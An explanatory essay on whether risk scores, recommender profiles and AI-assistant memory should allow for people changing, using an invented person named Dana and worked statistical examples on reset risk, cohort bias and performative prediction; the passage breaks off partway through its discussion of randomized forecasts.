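# Should AI systems that model people assume those people can change?

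## What the question is, and how three kinds of system model a person

Courts, probation services, streaming platforms and AI assistants all keep descriptions of individual people and act on them. A person model is any stored or computed description of an individual that a system uses to predict, rank or respond to that individual. Person models rely on records of the past, but people change, for better or worse, and a description that fitted someone five years ago may fit badly now. The question is whether these systems should allow for change, and in what sense.

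The worry is about as old as computerised criminal records. Alfred Blumstein, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled an early version in the National Institute of Justice's *Criminal Background Checks and Hiring Ex-Offenders* (2009), an interview about his research on old convictions. When criminal histories were first being computerised, someone objected that computers do not understand the Judeo-Christian concept of redemption, meaning the forgiveness of past misdeeds. The reply was that paper records had never understood it either, but computers could be taught to.

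One could teach these systems Blumstein's statistical approach, which searches the histories for the point at which a person's risk has fallen low enough to warrant hiring. Finding that point is useful, but it differs from forgiveness, because people forgive others who are still risky and sometimes refuse to forgive those who are now harmless.

An invented person, Dana, will help distinguish the possibilities. Five years ago she was 26, drank heavily and worked behind a bar. She missed a court hearing, and the court later convicted her of burglary and gave her a community sentence. Soon afterwards she stopped drinking and retrained as an electrician. Her "time clean", meaning time in the community without a new recorded offence, is five years.

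### Risk scores

A risk score is a number or category that indicates how likely a person is to do something, such as commit a new offence, within a set time. Developers build one from records of people whose later history they already know. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, a guide to the American tools, describes the data as a large spreadsheet with one row for each past case, columns for inputs such as age and number of prior arrests, and a column for whether the police rearrested the person within two years. A statistical procedure then finds the weights for the inputs that best reproduce the known outcomes. Howard and Dixon (2012) did this with 15,918 convicted offenders in England and Wales, and turned the result into a 100-point scale for violent reoffending.

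Some inputs are static factors, such as Dana's burglary conviction, which cannot improve. Others are dynamic factors, such as her drinking, which can improve or get worse. Some scores use only static factors. *OGRS 3* (Francis, Humphreys and colleagues, 2009) describes one such score, an English reconviction scale based on age, gender and criminal history.

Suppose the police arrest Dana tomorrow for something she denies. In an American court district that uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), staff will score her on nine factors. *How the PSA Works*, published by APPR, a project that supports users of the tool, lists them: her age, the current charge, any pending charge, and parts of her record. Staff can work out the score by hand. Under the weights in the Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the risk of missing a court date is scored out of a maximum of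 seven points, and Dana's points are as follows.

| Factor | Possible points | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Pending charge at the time of the offence | 1 | 0 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 0 |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 2 |

If she had missed that hearing last year instead, her total would be three. The tool converts the points to a scale from 1 to 6, and a local policy matches each score to conditions of release. A judge then decides, and can depart from the policy. None of the nine factors can show that Dana has stopped drinking, or would show it if she started again.

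The main English instrument, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), can take such facts into account. *Behind the numbers* (Hamilton and Ugwudike, 2023) describes the process. A probation officer interviews the person, who also fills in a questionnaire, and the officer scores matters such as accommodation, employability and alcohol misuse, often by judgement. Algorithms weight the entries to produce scores, which place the person in a low, medium, high or very high band. If Dana were convicted again and assessed, her sobriety and her new trade could both lower her score.

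A dynamic factor can reflect a change in the person only if somebody repeats the assessment. Hamilton and Ugwudike quote a report in which one prisoner complained, "Oasys is who I was, not who I am now." They also cite a prison inspectorate audit in which almost 20% of black and minority ethnic prisoners had no assessment completed or reviewed in the previous year.

Hamilton and Ugwudike call OASys an AI system. McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, instead class it as a structured actuarial tool without AI, and report that the Ministry of Justice planned to replace it during 2026. The label matters less for Dana than the consequences of the band. Thornden-Edwards (2026), writing as England's Chief Probation Officer in *Implementation of the Sentencing Act 2026 and associated changes to probation practice*, set out a scheme to start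 on 1 October 2026. It ties the intensity of supervision more explicitly to assessed risk, need and likelihood of reoffending, alongside professional judgement.

The names of risk groups can mislead. Fewer than 20% of people in the highest of the American federal pretrial tool's five risk groups go on to face a new charge, as The Appeal notes. Calibration is a better guide to what a score means. A tool is well calibrated if, among people given a risk of 30%, about 30% have the outcome. Hamilton and Ugwudike stress that such a figure describes a group, and that it would be a mistake to read it as one member's own chance. That seems slightly too strong, because 30% is a sensible estimate for an official who knows nothing else about the person. It stops being sensible once the official learns something relevant that the tool left out.

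Risk scores often leave out how long a person has gone without offending, and a score that does so can be right on average but wrong for individuals. Suppose 50 of the hundred people began their sentences last month and the other 50 have gone five years without offending. If 25 of the first group reoffend and five of the second do, a score of 30% for everybody is calibrated across the hundred, but it is far too low for the first group and three times too high for the second, which includes people like Dana. In *Revalidation*, a Ministry of Justice check on the tools used in England and Wales, Craik, Han and colleagues (2024) found that most were well calibrated overall, but that no tool then in use for general reoffending, or for violence broadly defined, took account of offence-free time.

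The quantity that does take account of it is the hazard, the chance that an event happens in the next period given that it has not happened so far. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, write it, for a new arrest in year *t*, as

h(t) = (people with a first new arrest in year *t*) ÷ (people with no new arrest before year *t*).

If the police rearrest 20 of 100 people in the first year, the hazard for that year is 20%. If they rearrest 8 of the remaining 80 in the second year, the hazard for that year is 10%. Blumstein and Nakamura point out that this is the number an employer needs when a background check finds an offence from *t* years ago and nothing since.

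The hazard can fall even if no one changes. Some of the hundred may never have been likely to reoffend, and each year the people who do reoffend drop out of the count, so low-risk people make up a growing share of those who remain. An employer doesn't need to know whether this or real change explains the fall, because the applicant's risk is low either way, but anyone claiming that people change does.

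### Recommender profiles

A recommender profile is what a recommender system infers about a person's tastes from past clicks, views and purchases. Slavkovik, Stachl and colleagues (2021) observe in *Digital Voodoo Dolls* that a social media platform holds two profiles of each user, one that the user edits and shows to others and one that the platform infers from the user's activity.

The inferred profile starts as a log of behaviour. In a common design, training then gives every user and every item a vector (a list of numbers) and adjusts the numbers until users' vectors line up with those of the items they chose. To rank new items, the system multiplies the user's vector by each item's vector, entry by entry, adds up the products, and puts the items with the highest totals first.

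In a simplified example, each vector has two entries, the first for cocktails and the second for electrical work. (Real vectors are much longer, and their entries have no labels.) In her bar years Dana watched 60 cocktail videos, each with the vector (1, 0), and since then she has watched 20 wiring videos, each with the vector (0, 1). If her profile is the plain average of all 80, it is (0.75, 0.25). A new cocktail video scores 0.75 and a new wiring video 0.25, so cocktails come first, although her last 20 choices were all about wiring.

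Designers can make old views count for less. At half weight, the 60 cocktail videos count as 30 and the profile becomes (0.6, 0.4), which still puts cocktails first. At quarter weight, they count as 15 and the profile becomes roughly (0.43, 0.57), which puts wiring first. So we learn very little from knowing that a system discounts old data unless we also know how fast. But if the discount is steep, a week of watching cocktail videos for a friend's wedding would outweigh a real and lasting interest in wiring.

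Dana also has no field in which to enter that she has stopped drinking. Slavkovik and colleagues emphasise this problem. They describe a type of model, the "digital voodoo doll" of their title, that draws on data from many institutions and that nobody can edit. It changes only after a lasting change in a person's behaviour, not when the person decides to change. Their argument is conceptual, without measurements of any actual platform, and they classify ordinary user models as still editable by the institution or the person. One of their examples does apply to ordinary recommenders. A system may put a user in the category "woman" because she clicks on what other women click on. If those women move on to other things and she does not, the system may reclassify her although she has stayed the same, which is the reverse of Dana's problem.

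### Assistant memory

Assistant memory consists of notes or past conversations that an AI assistant carries into later conversations with the same user. This memory changes the prompt, which is the text the language model receives before it answers, but not the model itself.

These systems typically work in three steps. In extraction, software turns part of a conversation into a short note, either because the user asked for one or because the model selected the detail itself. The system then stores the note, usually with a vector that encodes its meaning. When the user writes again, a retrieval step finds stored notes close in meaning to the new message and copies them into the prompt. Probation staff in England already use the same sort of search on case notes. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe a tool in the national case management system that finds related notes even when the wording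 differs or the search terms are misspelled.

Things can go wrong for Dana at each step. Say that two years ago she asked an assistant to help with a job application, and explained that she had had a drinking problem at the time of her conviction and used to work in a bar. Extraction might lose the past tense and produce the note "User has a drinking problem and a burglary conviction. Works in hospitality." Today she asks for ideas for a colleague's leaving party, retrieval matches the party to the note about drinking, and the assistant suggests only venues that don't serve alcohol. She may be grateful or humiliated, and the assistant can't tell which from the note. A more flattering note, such as "User does not drink", would be just as outdated if she relapsed, and could do more harm.

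A note is easier to correct than a vector. Anyone can read it, it can carry a date, and Dana could correct it with one sentence. But it lacks the checks that a risk score has. Nobody follows up a thousand notes about drinking to see how many are still true, so notes have no equivalent of calibration unless researchers build a test for it.

### Four meanings of "people can change"

Someone who says that a system should assume that people can change may be asking for any of four things.

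The mildest request is that the model let a person's present state differ from their past one, as OASys does when an officer scores Dana's drinking as it is today. A different request is that old evidence lose weight. Some existing tools meet only one of these requests. The PSA gives a missed hearing less weight after two years, though it doesn't discount old convictions, and it has no input for sobriety or work. The English predictor of violence that Craik and colleagues found in use included dynamic factors but left out offence-free time. The reconviction scale of Francis and colleagues has three static inputs and none for present circumstances.

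Both requests concern the description of the person. One can also ask that the decision give the person a chance, even before the description improves. In his 2009 interview, Blumstein urged that people just out of prison get help finding jobs, even though their risk of reoffending is highest then, because work helps keep them out of trouble in those first years. Thornden-Edwards describes a more cautious approach in England, where a community order can end early, but only on evidence of progress.

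Finally, one can ask for the record to be removed. In Blumstein and Nakamura's New York data, people whose only arrests were sealed did not appear, and they would presumably pass a background check as never arrested. Sealing involves no estimate of whether someone has changed, so it treats a person who has changed the same as one who will reoffend next month. Removal can also fail unnoticed. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that deleting an inferred profile achieves little while the underlying data remain, since a system can rebuild the profile.

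A case from Blumstein's interview shows why the differences matter. A man had moved into his mother's public housing apartment to look after her because she had dementia. The housing rules excluded anyone with a drug conviction, so officials told him he could not live there, even though his conviction was 25 years old and his record had been clean since. A more accurate model of him would not have helped, because the rule did not use one. He needed either someone with the discretion to make an exception or a record that had lapsed.

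There are four views on how systems should treat people like him and Dana. The first, the statistical view, is that whether a person has changed is a factual question, which a model should estimate from the data, ideally as of the day of the check rather than the last offence. The second judges a prediction by the effects of acting on it, so even an accurate score can be a bad one to use. The third, held by some philosophers, is that we owe it to one another to stay open to the possibility that people will change, whatever the evidence. The fourth is that people should be able to leave their records behind, so that after long enough there is nothing left to score.

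## The view that models should estimate change from the data

People who take the statistical view start from the old observation that what someone has done is a good guide to what they will do. They can still accept that people change. If Dana has changed, her record should gradually show it as years pass without a new arrest, and a good model would pick up as much of the change as the record allows. It would do the same for someone whose life was getting worse.

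Accuracy matters because errors in either direction can hurt someone. *The Predictive Validity of the SAPROF-SO for Success on Supervised Release*, a study of men convicted of sexual offences, describes how judges who rely on scores built only from static factors may keep detaining men who are unlikely to reoffend and discharge others who are still dangerous. Lowering every risk estimate out of kindness would free more of the men who are unlikely to reoffend, but also more of those who are still dangerous.

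People who hold this view accept mercy in decisions about a person, but think it should not alter the forecast. Suppose that Dana's chance of a new conviction in the next year is 8%, and a sympathetic developer adjusts the model to give 4%. An employer may now hire her. But the probation service uses the same number to decide who gets a place on a course for people at risk of relapse, and Dana drops down the list. An employer who saw the true figure could still have hired her, knowing the risk.

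High risk scores sometimes bring help. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a field trial in Johnson County, Kansas, where a mental health team with limited time used forecasts of who would return to jail to choose whom to contact. More than half of the people in the highest-risk group were back in jail within a year. The outreach worked best among those at highest risk, so lowering their scores out of mercy would have led the team to contact other people instead.

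One forecast can also serve several decisions with different cut-offs. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* (Yukhnenko, Blackwood and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the label "high risk" brings extra support, false alarms do little harm and the cut-off can be low. If the label brings restrictions, there is a case for a higher cut-off. Separating the forecast from the decision in this way works only where somebody has discretion over the decision, and the man who moved in with his mother had no such official to appeal to.

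### The reset principle

A frozen score is a risk score calculated at conviction or release and still used years later. Employers and landlords often rely on something like it. When a background check turns up an old offence, they judge the applicant by how risky such offenders are just after conviction or release.

*Providing Another Chance* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022), a RAND Corporation report, proposes the reset principle, under which any tool used for background checks should estimate a person's risk as of the day of the check rather than the day of the conviction.

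The mathematics comes from medicine, where researchers estimate how long patients with a given diagnosis survive. Here "survival" means staying in the community without a new conviction. Let S(t) be the share of people who are still clean after *t* years. For someone who has already been clean for *s* years, the chance of a new conviction in the next *n* years is

1 − S(s + n) ÷ S(s).

With *n* = 1, this is the hazard for the coming year. A score that is never updated would be 1 − S(*n*), which still counts the people who dropped out in the first *s* years.

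Bushway and colleagues built their model from the North Carolina conviction records of more than a million people. They first plotted how S(t) falls in general, then used machine learning to estimate a separate curve for each kind of criminal history. Risk fell quickly with clean time. After long enough, even people who started in the highest-risk group, with the longest records, had a similar risk to those who started in the lowest. The model was well calibrated.

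*Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (2022), a summary of the report, lists the report's conditions for any such model. Developers should use convictions rather than arrests, have at least ten years of records, check calibration, and test the model on people whose data they did not use to build it. They must also choose the right population, meaning people with records who are not currently in prison. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *A radical new approach to measuring recidivism risk* contrasts the RAND method with official American figures that follow people from their last contact with the justice system. The difference matters because someone who goes to prison five times has five chances of appearing in a group of released prisoners, while someone who goes once has one, so these groups overrepresent people who keep returning.

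RAND's *Having Trouble Finding Good Workers?* (2026) gives the newest figures. For someone first convicted of a misdemeanour at 22, the risk of another conviction is 3% a year after one clean year and 1.6% after nine. RAND adds that a 30-year-old with a record and eight clean years is less likely to be convicted in the next year than a 20-year-old is to get a first conviction. This comparison slightly favours the 30-year-old, because risk also falls after 20 for people without records. An employer choosing between two 30-year-olds, one with a record and one without, needs a comparison at the same age. But an employer willing to hire 20-year-olds has little reason to reject the 30-year-old because of risk.

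In *Safe to Hire*, Chase, Bushway and colleagues (2026) built a successor to the North Carolina model using records from seven states. They found that it outperformed some existing approaches, but they still see problems with fairness and with using it in practice.

Despite its name, the reset principle depends on old records. To credit Dana with five clean years, somebody must keep her record and watch for new convictions throughout that time. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center notes that this long-term surveillance raises privacy questions. An accurate model of how people stop offending also needs these old records, which some people want to expire.

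### Falling risk without change

A falling risk does not prove that people change, because risk also falls when high-risk people drop out of the count. RAND's *Resetting the Record* (2024) treats it as proof, putting its figures on reconviction under the heading "People change". Two invented populations show how closely the effect of people dropping out can resemble the effect of people changing.

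In case A, each person's hazard stays the same for life. It is 30% a year for half the people and 3% for the other half. In case B, everyone starts at 30%, and after each year without an event, a person still at 30% has a 20% chance of dropping permanently to 3%.

If each case starts with 1,000 people, about 84 of the 500 high-risk people in case A are still clean after five years (500 × 0.7⁵), along with 429 of the 500 low-risk people (500 × 0.97⁵). The average risk among these 513 is (84 × 30% + 429 × 3%) ÷ 513, or 7.4%. In case B, 329 people are still clean after five years. 55 are still at 30% and 274 have dropped to 3%, so their average risk is 7.5%.

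| | Case A: nobody changes | Case B: people change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at the start | 16.5% | 30% |
| Risk after five clean years | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| Risk after ten clean years | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Low-risk share of those clean for five years | 84% | 83% |
| Share of those clean for five years who have changed | 0% | 83% |

An employer would get nearly the same forecast in both worlds for an applicant with five clean years, even though most such applicants have changed in one world and none have in the other.

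One might reply that the cases differ at the start, so good data on the early years would show which world we are in. That is true of these two. But there is another population without any change that matches case B exactly, in every year. Let 65.9% of people have a hazard of 44% for life, and 34.1% have one of 3%. The reason is that a high-risk person in case B has a 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 chance of getting through a year clean and still being high-risk at the end of it. Working this through, the share of people still clean after *t* years is

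S(t) = 0.659 × 0.56ᵗ + 0.341 × 0.97ᵗ,

which is also the formula for two fixed groups, one with a 56% chance of staying clean each year and the other with a 97% chance. No amount of data on first reconvictions could tell these two populations apart.

So a developer can give Dana credit for her five years without assuming that people change, by letting the forecast depend on clean time. The harmful assumption is that everybody keeps the average risk their group had at the start. In case A, where nobody changes, that assumption would leave Dana with a score of 16.5%, more than twice the right figure. A score that is never updated is inaccurate whether or not people change.

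Whether people change matters much more to someone trying to reduce crime. In case B, a programme that raised the yearly chance of dropping to low risk from 20% to 40% would raise the share of people who stay clean for five years from 33% to 44%. If the groups were fixed, there would be no drop in risk for the programme to speed up. But a good enough test could then pick out the low-risk people on the day of sentencing, which would be impossible in case B because people would not yet differ in risk.

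A developer also should not assume that risk always falls steadily. *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend* found that the hazard was roughly flat for the first ten years and then fell sharply, perhaps because of slow prosecutions, chance, or the effect of supervision. Neither of the invented cases allows for people getting worse.

### Reassessing a person

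Yukhnenko and colleagues compared a frozen model with two that update, using data on 59,676 people who received community sentences in Sweden between 2007 and 2013. They linked national registers of crime, health care, employment and housing, and forecast each person's chance of reoffending within two years, first at sentencing and then every month for three years. Each month they included only people who had not yet reoffended.

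The frozen model used what was known at sentencing. A second model used the same facts but let the underlying hazard change with clean time. The full model also updated people's circumstances and recorded harmful events, such as a psychiatric admission, an overdose, a head injury or being violently assaulted. The researchers tested whether each kind of event mattered most when it had happened in the past week, in the past month, or at any time since the sentence.

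The full model has the form

P(reoffending) = 1 − exp(−H × M),

where H is the baseline hazard for someone with that much clean time and M is a multiplier that depends on the person's own risk factors. With invented numbers, suppose that Dana's multiplier at sentencing was 1.5 and the baseline was 0.20. Her risk was then 1 − exp(−0.30), or 26%. Two clean years later the baseline is 0.10 and her risk is 14%. If she then lands in hospital after a drinking bout, and this raises her multiplier to 2.1, her risk goes back up to 19%, although she has committed no offence.

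The frozen model was well calibrated at the start, but as the months passed it substantially overestimated risk at every level. Adding clean time fixed most of this. Updating circumstances and events as well improved the forecasts slightly more. The researchers scored how well each model ranked people by risk, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. For violent offences in the regions held back for testing, the frozen model scored 0.73, the clean-time model 0.74 and the full model 0.75.

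This pattern makes sense because everyone still in the study in a given month has the same clean time, so accounting for it lowers all the scores together and barely changes their order. To tell Dana apart from someone else with the same clean time, a model needs new information about Dana. The registers provided little of this, since they updated employment only once a year and did not record whether someone had completed a rehabilitation programme.

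Yukhnenko and colleagues say that most standard tools don't account for time spent without reoffending. They mention England's OASys as an exception for violence, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the Ministry of Justice's own check.

When officers score dynamic factors by hand, they need to know how soon the scores become out of date. In *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time*, Lee, Babchishin and colleagues examined two Canadian tools for men under supervision for sexual offences. STABLE-2007 has 13 items for things that change over months or years, such as impulsivity, and its interview usually takes 90 to 120 minutes. ACUTE-2007 has seven items for things that can change within days, such as substance abuse or access to victims, and adds five to ten minutes to a routine meeting.

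The researchers took real sequences of assessments, from one sample of 795 men and another of 4,221, and worked out what the scores would have been if officers had reassessed less often. To simulate a 30-day interval, for example, they replaced any score recorded within 30 days of an earlier one with that earlier score. More recent scores predicted reoffending better. They recommend an ACUTE-2007 assessment at every meeting or at least every 30 days. Their results favour repeating STABLE-2007 every six months rather than every twelve, though they accept that the gain has to justify the long interview.

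Reassessment doesn't always improve prediction. Rieger, Perley-Robertson and Serin (2024), in *Examining Trajectories of Change on the Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-Entry*, studied another dynamic tool in Iowa. Across 33,965 assessments of 4,736 people, scores changed only slightly over time. In a larger sample of 11,421 people, scores from the start of supervision predicted new crimes, and reassessments did not improve the prediction. Perhaps few of these people changed much, or perhaps busy officers copied most of the last assessment into the next one, so the tool wasn't really measuring change.

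### Changing from one day to the next

People also vary over much shorter periods, and this variation is easy to confuse with lasting change. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) took three posts, from three different forums, by each of 1,667 Reddit users. Software extracted features of each post, and a language model then used them to fill in personality questionnaires as if it were the writer, which gave scores on 26 dimensions, including extraversion, values and attitudes to risk. Only 26% of the variation in the scores was between people, and the other 74% was within the same person from one forum to another. With a second method of extraction, the within-person share was 72%.

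The exact within-person share should be treated with caution because it includes measurement noise, as Harry and Feng (2026) acknowledge in *Personas Are Not People*. There may be a lot of noise, since the two methods' scores for the same posts on the same dimension had an average correlation of just 0.06. Harry and Feng answer that the methods agreed much better on the overall shape of a person's profile, with an average correlation of 0.71, but that could happen if most people's profiles have a similar shape. The general direction of the result is better supported by the decades of personality research they cite, in which most variation in trait-related behaviour is within persons, from one moment to the next.

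None of this shows that people change in the sense that matters to Dana. The posts came from different settings, and the researchers did not test whether anyone became a different sort of person over the years. Someone can be anxious in one forum and confident in another every week for decades. One theory that Harry and Feng draw on treats a trait as the range of a person's momentary states around a steady level, so a person can vary widely from moment to moment and still have a stable character.

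For anyone building a person model, the finding is mainly a warning about small samples. If a share *r* of the variation lies between people, and a system has *n* observations of someone from randomly chosen settings, the best estimate of the person's steady level keeps only this fraction of their observed distance from the average:

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With *r* at 0.27, the fraction is 0.27 for one observation and 0.79 for ten. If one message from Dana sounds ten points more anxious than average, the best guess is that she is usually about three points above average. If ten messages average ten points above, the best guess rises to about eight. The same arithmetic applies to apparent change, so one cheerful message after a gloomy year is weak evidence of recovery, as one bad night is of relapse.

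### When the world changes

A model can also go wrong because the conditions of life have changed since its developers collected the data. Montana, Nagin and colleagues tested this in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023), with data on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. The older group were born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger group in the mid-1990s. The researchers trained models on the older group to predict, from factors such as sex, race, self-control and family poverty, whether the police would arrest someone between the ages of 17 and 24. Then they applied the models to the younger group.

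The models were almost perfectly calibrated on the older group. On the younger group, a simple model overpredicted arrests by about 89%, and a model with 35 inputs overpredicted them by about 56%. Among younger people to whom the simple model gave a 40% risk, about 21% were arrested. The error appeared within each racial group the researchers examined. Adding arrests at 17 or 18 as an input reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

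The arrest rate had fallen, but developers could not have corrected for this just by scaling all the scores down, because the weights had changed too. Having a first-generation immigrant as a caregiver went with a lower risk of arrest in the older group and a higher risk in the younger group. Which weights changed varied by model, so the argument doesn't depend much on this example. The models also ranked young people differently. The quarter rated riskiest by models trained on the older group shared, on average, only 53% of its members with the quarter rated riskiest by models trained on the younger group.

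The reset principle doesn't address this problem, which Montana and colleagues call cohort bias. Resetting updates Dana's own clean time, but the weights still come from people who lived through an earlier period. The aims of resetting and avoiding cohort bias also conflict. Bushway and colleagues want at least ten years of records so that a model can follow people for long enough, which means learning from people convicted a decade or more ago. The data for *Safe to Hire* run from 1992 to 2021, a period that covers much of the fall in American crime.

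Montana and colleagues suggest giving older data less weight and updating tools more often. New York City, for example, used one pretrial tool from 2003 to 2020 without an update. Robert Sampson, one of the four researchers, argued in a 2026 essay for Vital City that updating alone will not be enough, and that developers would also need to model how the meaning of each risk factor shifts between generations. That takes a theory of why the generations differ, and such theories are open to dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Marked by Time* (2025), a post on Sampson's book about the same research, questions whether the estimated effects of guns, death and lead exposure would hold up outside the data that produced them.

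An old tool could also make people look less dangerous than they are, if it was trained in a quiet period and used in a violent one. Montana and colleagues note that many of the falling trends have since levelled off or reversed. They studied a sample of the general population, and left it to later work to test whether the same bias appears for people who already have criminal records.

### What the records measure

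The statistical view is weakest when its holders ignore how the data were produced. An arrest record, for example, depends on both what people did and how the police responded. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the Chicago data, which found that changes in behaviour and enforcement contributed about equally to the gap between the generations.

Suppose 20% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a burglary each year. If the police catch half of the burglars in one and a quarter in the other, the records will show rates of 10% and 5%. A model trained on these records will estimate twice the risk for people in the first neighbourhood. It will also pass a calibration check against the next year's records, because the same police produce those records.

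Clean time has the same flaw, since it means time without a *recorded* offence. Sampson reports that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020. A person who used drugs throughout those years might have built up a long clean period and looked reformed only because the police were making fewer arrests. Bushway and colleagues recommend using convictions instead of arrests, which excludes arrests that didn't lead to a conviction but still misses undetected offences.

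Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace the problem to the 1920s, when, they argue, risk assessment grew out of the belief that an inferior class of people, tainted from birth, commits most crime. A bad origin doesn't make today's forecasts false, and the reset principle is about as far from that belief as a risk model can get. But someone who believed that people are born criminals would design a score that is set at conviction and never updated.

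Defenders of accuracy can accept much of this. Bushway and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions may reflect racial bias in the justice system, but argue that the fair comparison is with current practice, which includes blanket bans on people with records. Even an imperfect tool could help applicants whom current practice excludes. Montana and colleagues make a similar point about judges, who may also be relying on memories of a more violent time.

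That reply works if the records are only distorted, but it is weaker if officials' use of the scores helps produce the outcomes. Sampson describes a "character trap", in which someone loses a job or an apartment because of an inflated prediction, and the loss pushes them towards the behaviour it forecast. Anyone who later checked the prediction against the record would find it had been right.

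## The view that a prediction should be judged by what it brings about

A developer who cares only about accuracy would find nothing to correct in Sampson's character trap, but people who judge a prediction by its effects would object because they want to know how the person would have behaved if given a lower score.

Researchers call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates that the change can go in either direction. A platform that expects a visitor to like a video shows it prominently, which makes a click more likely, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A traffic service that reports a clear road sends drivers there until the road is full, so the prediction is self-negating. Sometimes self-negation is the aim. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and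 colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that staff can help them. When that help leads a pupil to graduate, the forecast looks less accurate.

The problem is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a public forecast could still be right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell their argument with a drawing. R(s) is the outcome when a forecaster publishes the figure s, with both between 0 and 1. If R is drawn as an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point R(s) = s, so a forecaster who publishes that figure will be right.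 The argument holds only if small changes in the forecast never produce sudden jumps in the outcome. It doesn't establish whether the outcome is good, or whether other figures would also have come true.

### What retraining settles on

Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. Normally a developer looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. In their framework the data depend on the model. Write θ for the model's settings, z for one person's record including the outcome, and D(θ) for the population of records that results once people use the model. The loss is the size of the model's error on one record. The performative risk is then

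PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

which is the average error that a model makes on the data its own use produces. ("Risk" here means expected error, not anyone's chance of reoffending.)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that the first model produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average error on the data it would produce if used. If predictions had no effect on the data, the same model would be both.

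Suppose everyone in a group gets the same score, and their true chance of reoffending is 0.2 + 0.5 × score, perhaps because employers avoid people with high scores. Before anyone uses the tool, 20% reoffend, so the developers publish a score of 0.2. That raises the true rate to 30%. They retrain on the new data and publish 0.3, and the rate rises to 35%. With further retraining it rises to 37.5% and then towards 40%, where it levels off because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The score is then perfectly calibrated, but people are twice as likely to reoffend as they would be with a score of zero.

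Retraining doesn't always settle down like this. Perdomo and his colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β.

The sensitivity, ε, is how far the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from their best values, and β measures how much the slope of the loss can change when a record changes by one unit. Roughly, the data's response to the model must be weak enough relative to how firmly the data determine the best fit. In the example, with squared error as the loss, ε is 0.5 and both γ and β are 2, so the condition holds. Under the theorem, each round also multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ ÷ γ. That is one half in the example, and the scores above close the gap at exactly that rate.

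The stable score in this example is not the optimal one. If reoffending counts as 1 and not reoffending as 0, the average squared error is 0.2 + 0.1 × score, which is 0.24 for the calibrated score of 0.4 and 0.20 for a score of zero. The score of zero understates everybody's risk by 20 percentage points, but its average error is smaller because reoffending becomes rarer, and rare events are easier to predict.

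The developers couldn't discover this from their own data. While they use a score of 0.4, 40% of people reoffend, and on those records a score of zero has an error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for their own score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. They distinguish learning, which means fitting the data as they are, from steering, which means moving people to where the errors are smaller.

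### Two scores that both come true

Now suppose that Dana will lose her job if her score is above 0.5. Her chance of reoffending is 0.6 without the job and 0.3 with it. The developers could give people like her a score of either 0.6 or 0.3, and both scores would be calibrated and stable. If the score is 0.6, employers dismiss them and 60% reoffend, while if it is 0.3, they keep their jobs and 30% reoffend.

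The developers' first guess determines which prediction they end up with. A guess of 0.55 leads to 0.6 after one round of retraining, and a guess of 0.45 leads to 0.3. The convergence theorem does not apply here, because a tiny change in the score around 0.5 makes the outcome jump, so no finite ε describes the response.

Developers who have only used the higher score will see records in which people like Dana are all out of work and 60% of them reoffend. They can't learn from these records, or from more of the same kind, what such people do when they have jobs, and they might well conclude that people like Dana don't change. Developers who have only used the lower score also can't see how much harm a higher one would do.

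Choosing the more accurate score doesn't reliably lead to the better outcome. It does here, since the squared error is 0.24 for the higher score and 0.21 for the lower. But if losing a job raised the risk to 0.9, the higher score would be 0.9 and its squared error only 0.09. Almost everyone who lost a job would then reoffend, as predicted, so the performatively optimal model would be one whose scores put people out of work.

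### Accurate forecasts that are worth little

Some forecasts lead to actions that make them wrong. Suppose that anyone who scores above 0.5 gets a place on a support programme, which cuts their risk from 0.6 to 0.3. No score can then be right, because a score of 0.6 leads to a risk of 0.3, and a score of 0.3 leads to a risk of 0.6. A model retrained on the results would alternate between the two scores indefinitely.

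Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasts can be accurate even in cases like this if they are randomized. Suppose two thirds of the group, chosen at random, get a score of exactly 0.5 and the rest get a score slightly above it. The first set reoffend at 60% and the second at 30%, which averages out at 50%. Since the two scores are almost identical, the forecasts will pass any calibration test that varies smoothly with the score.

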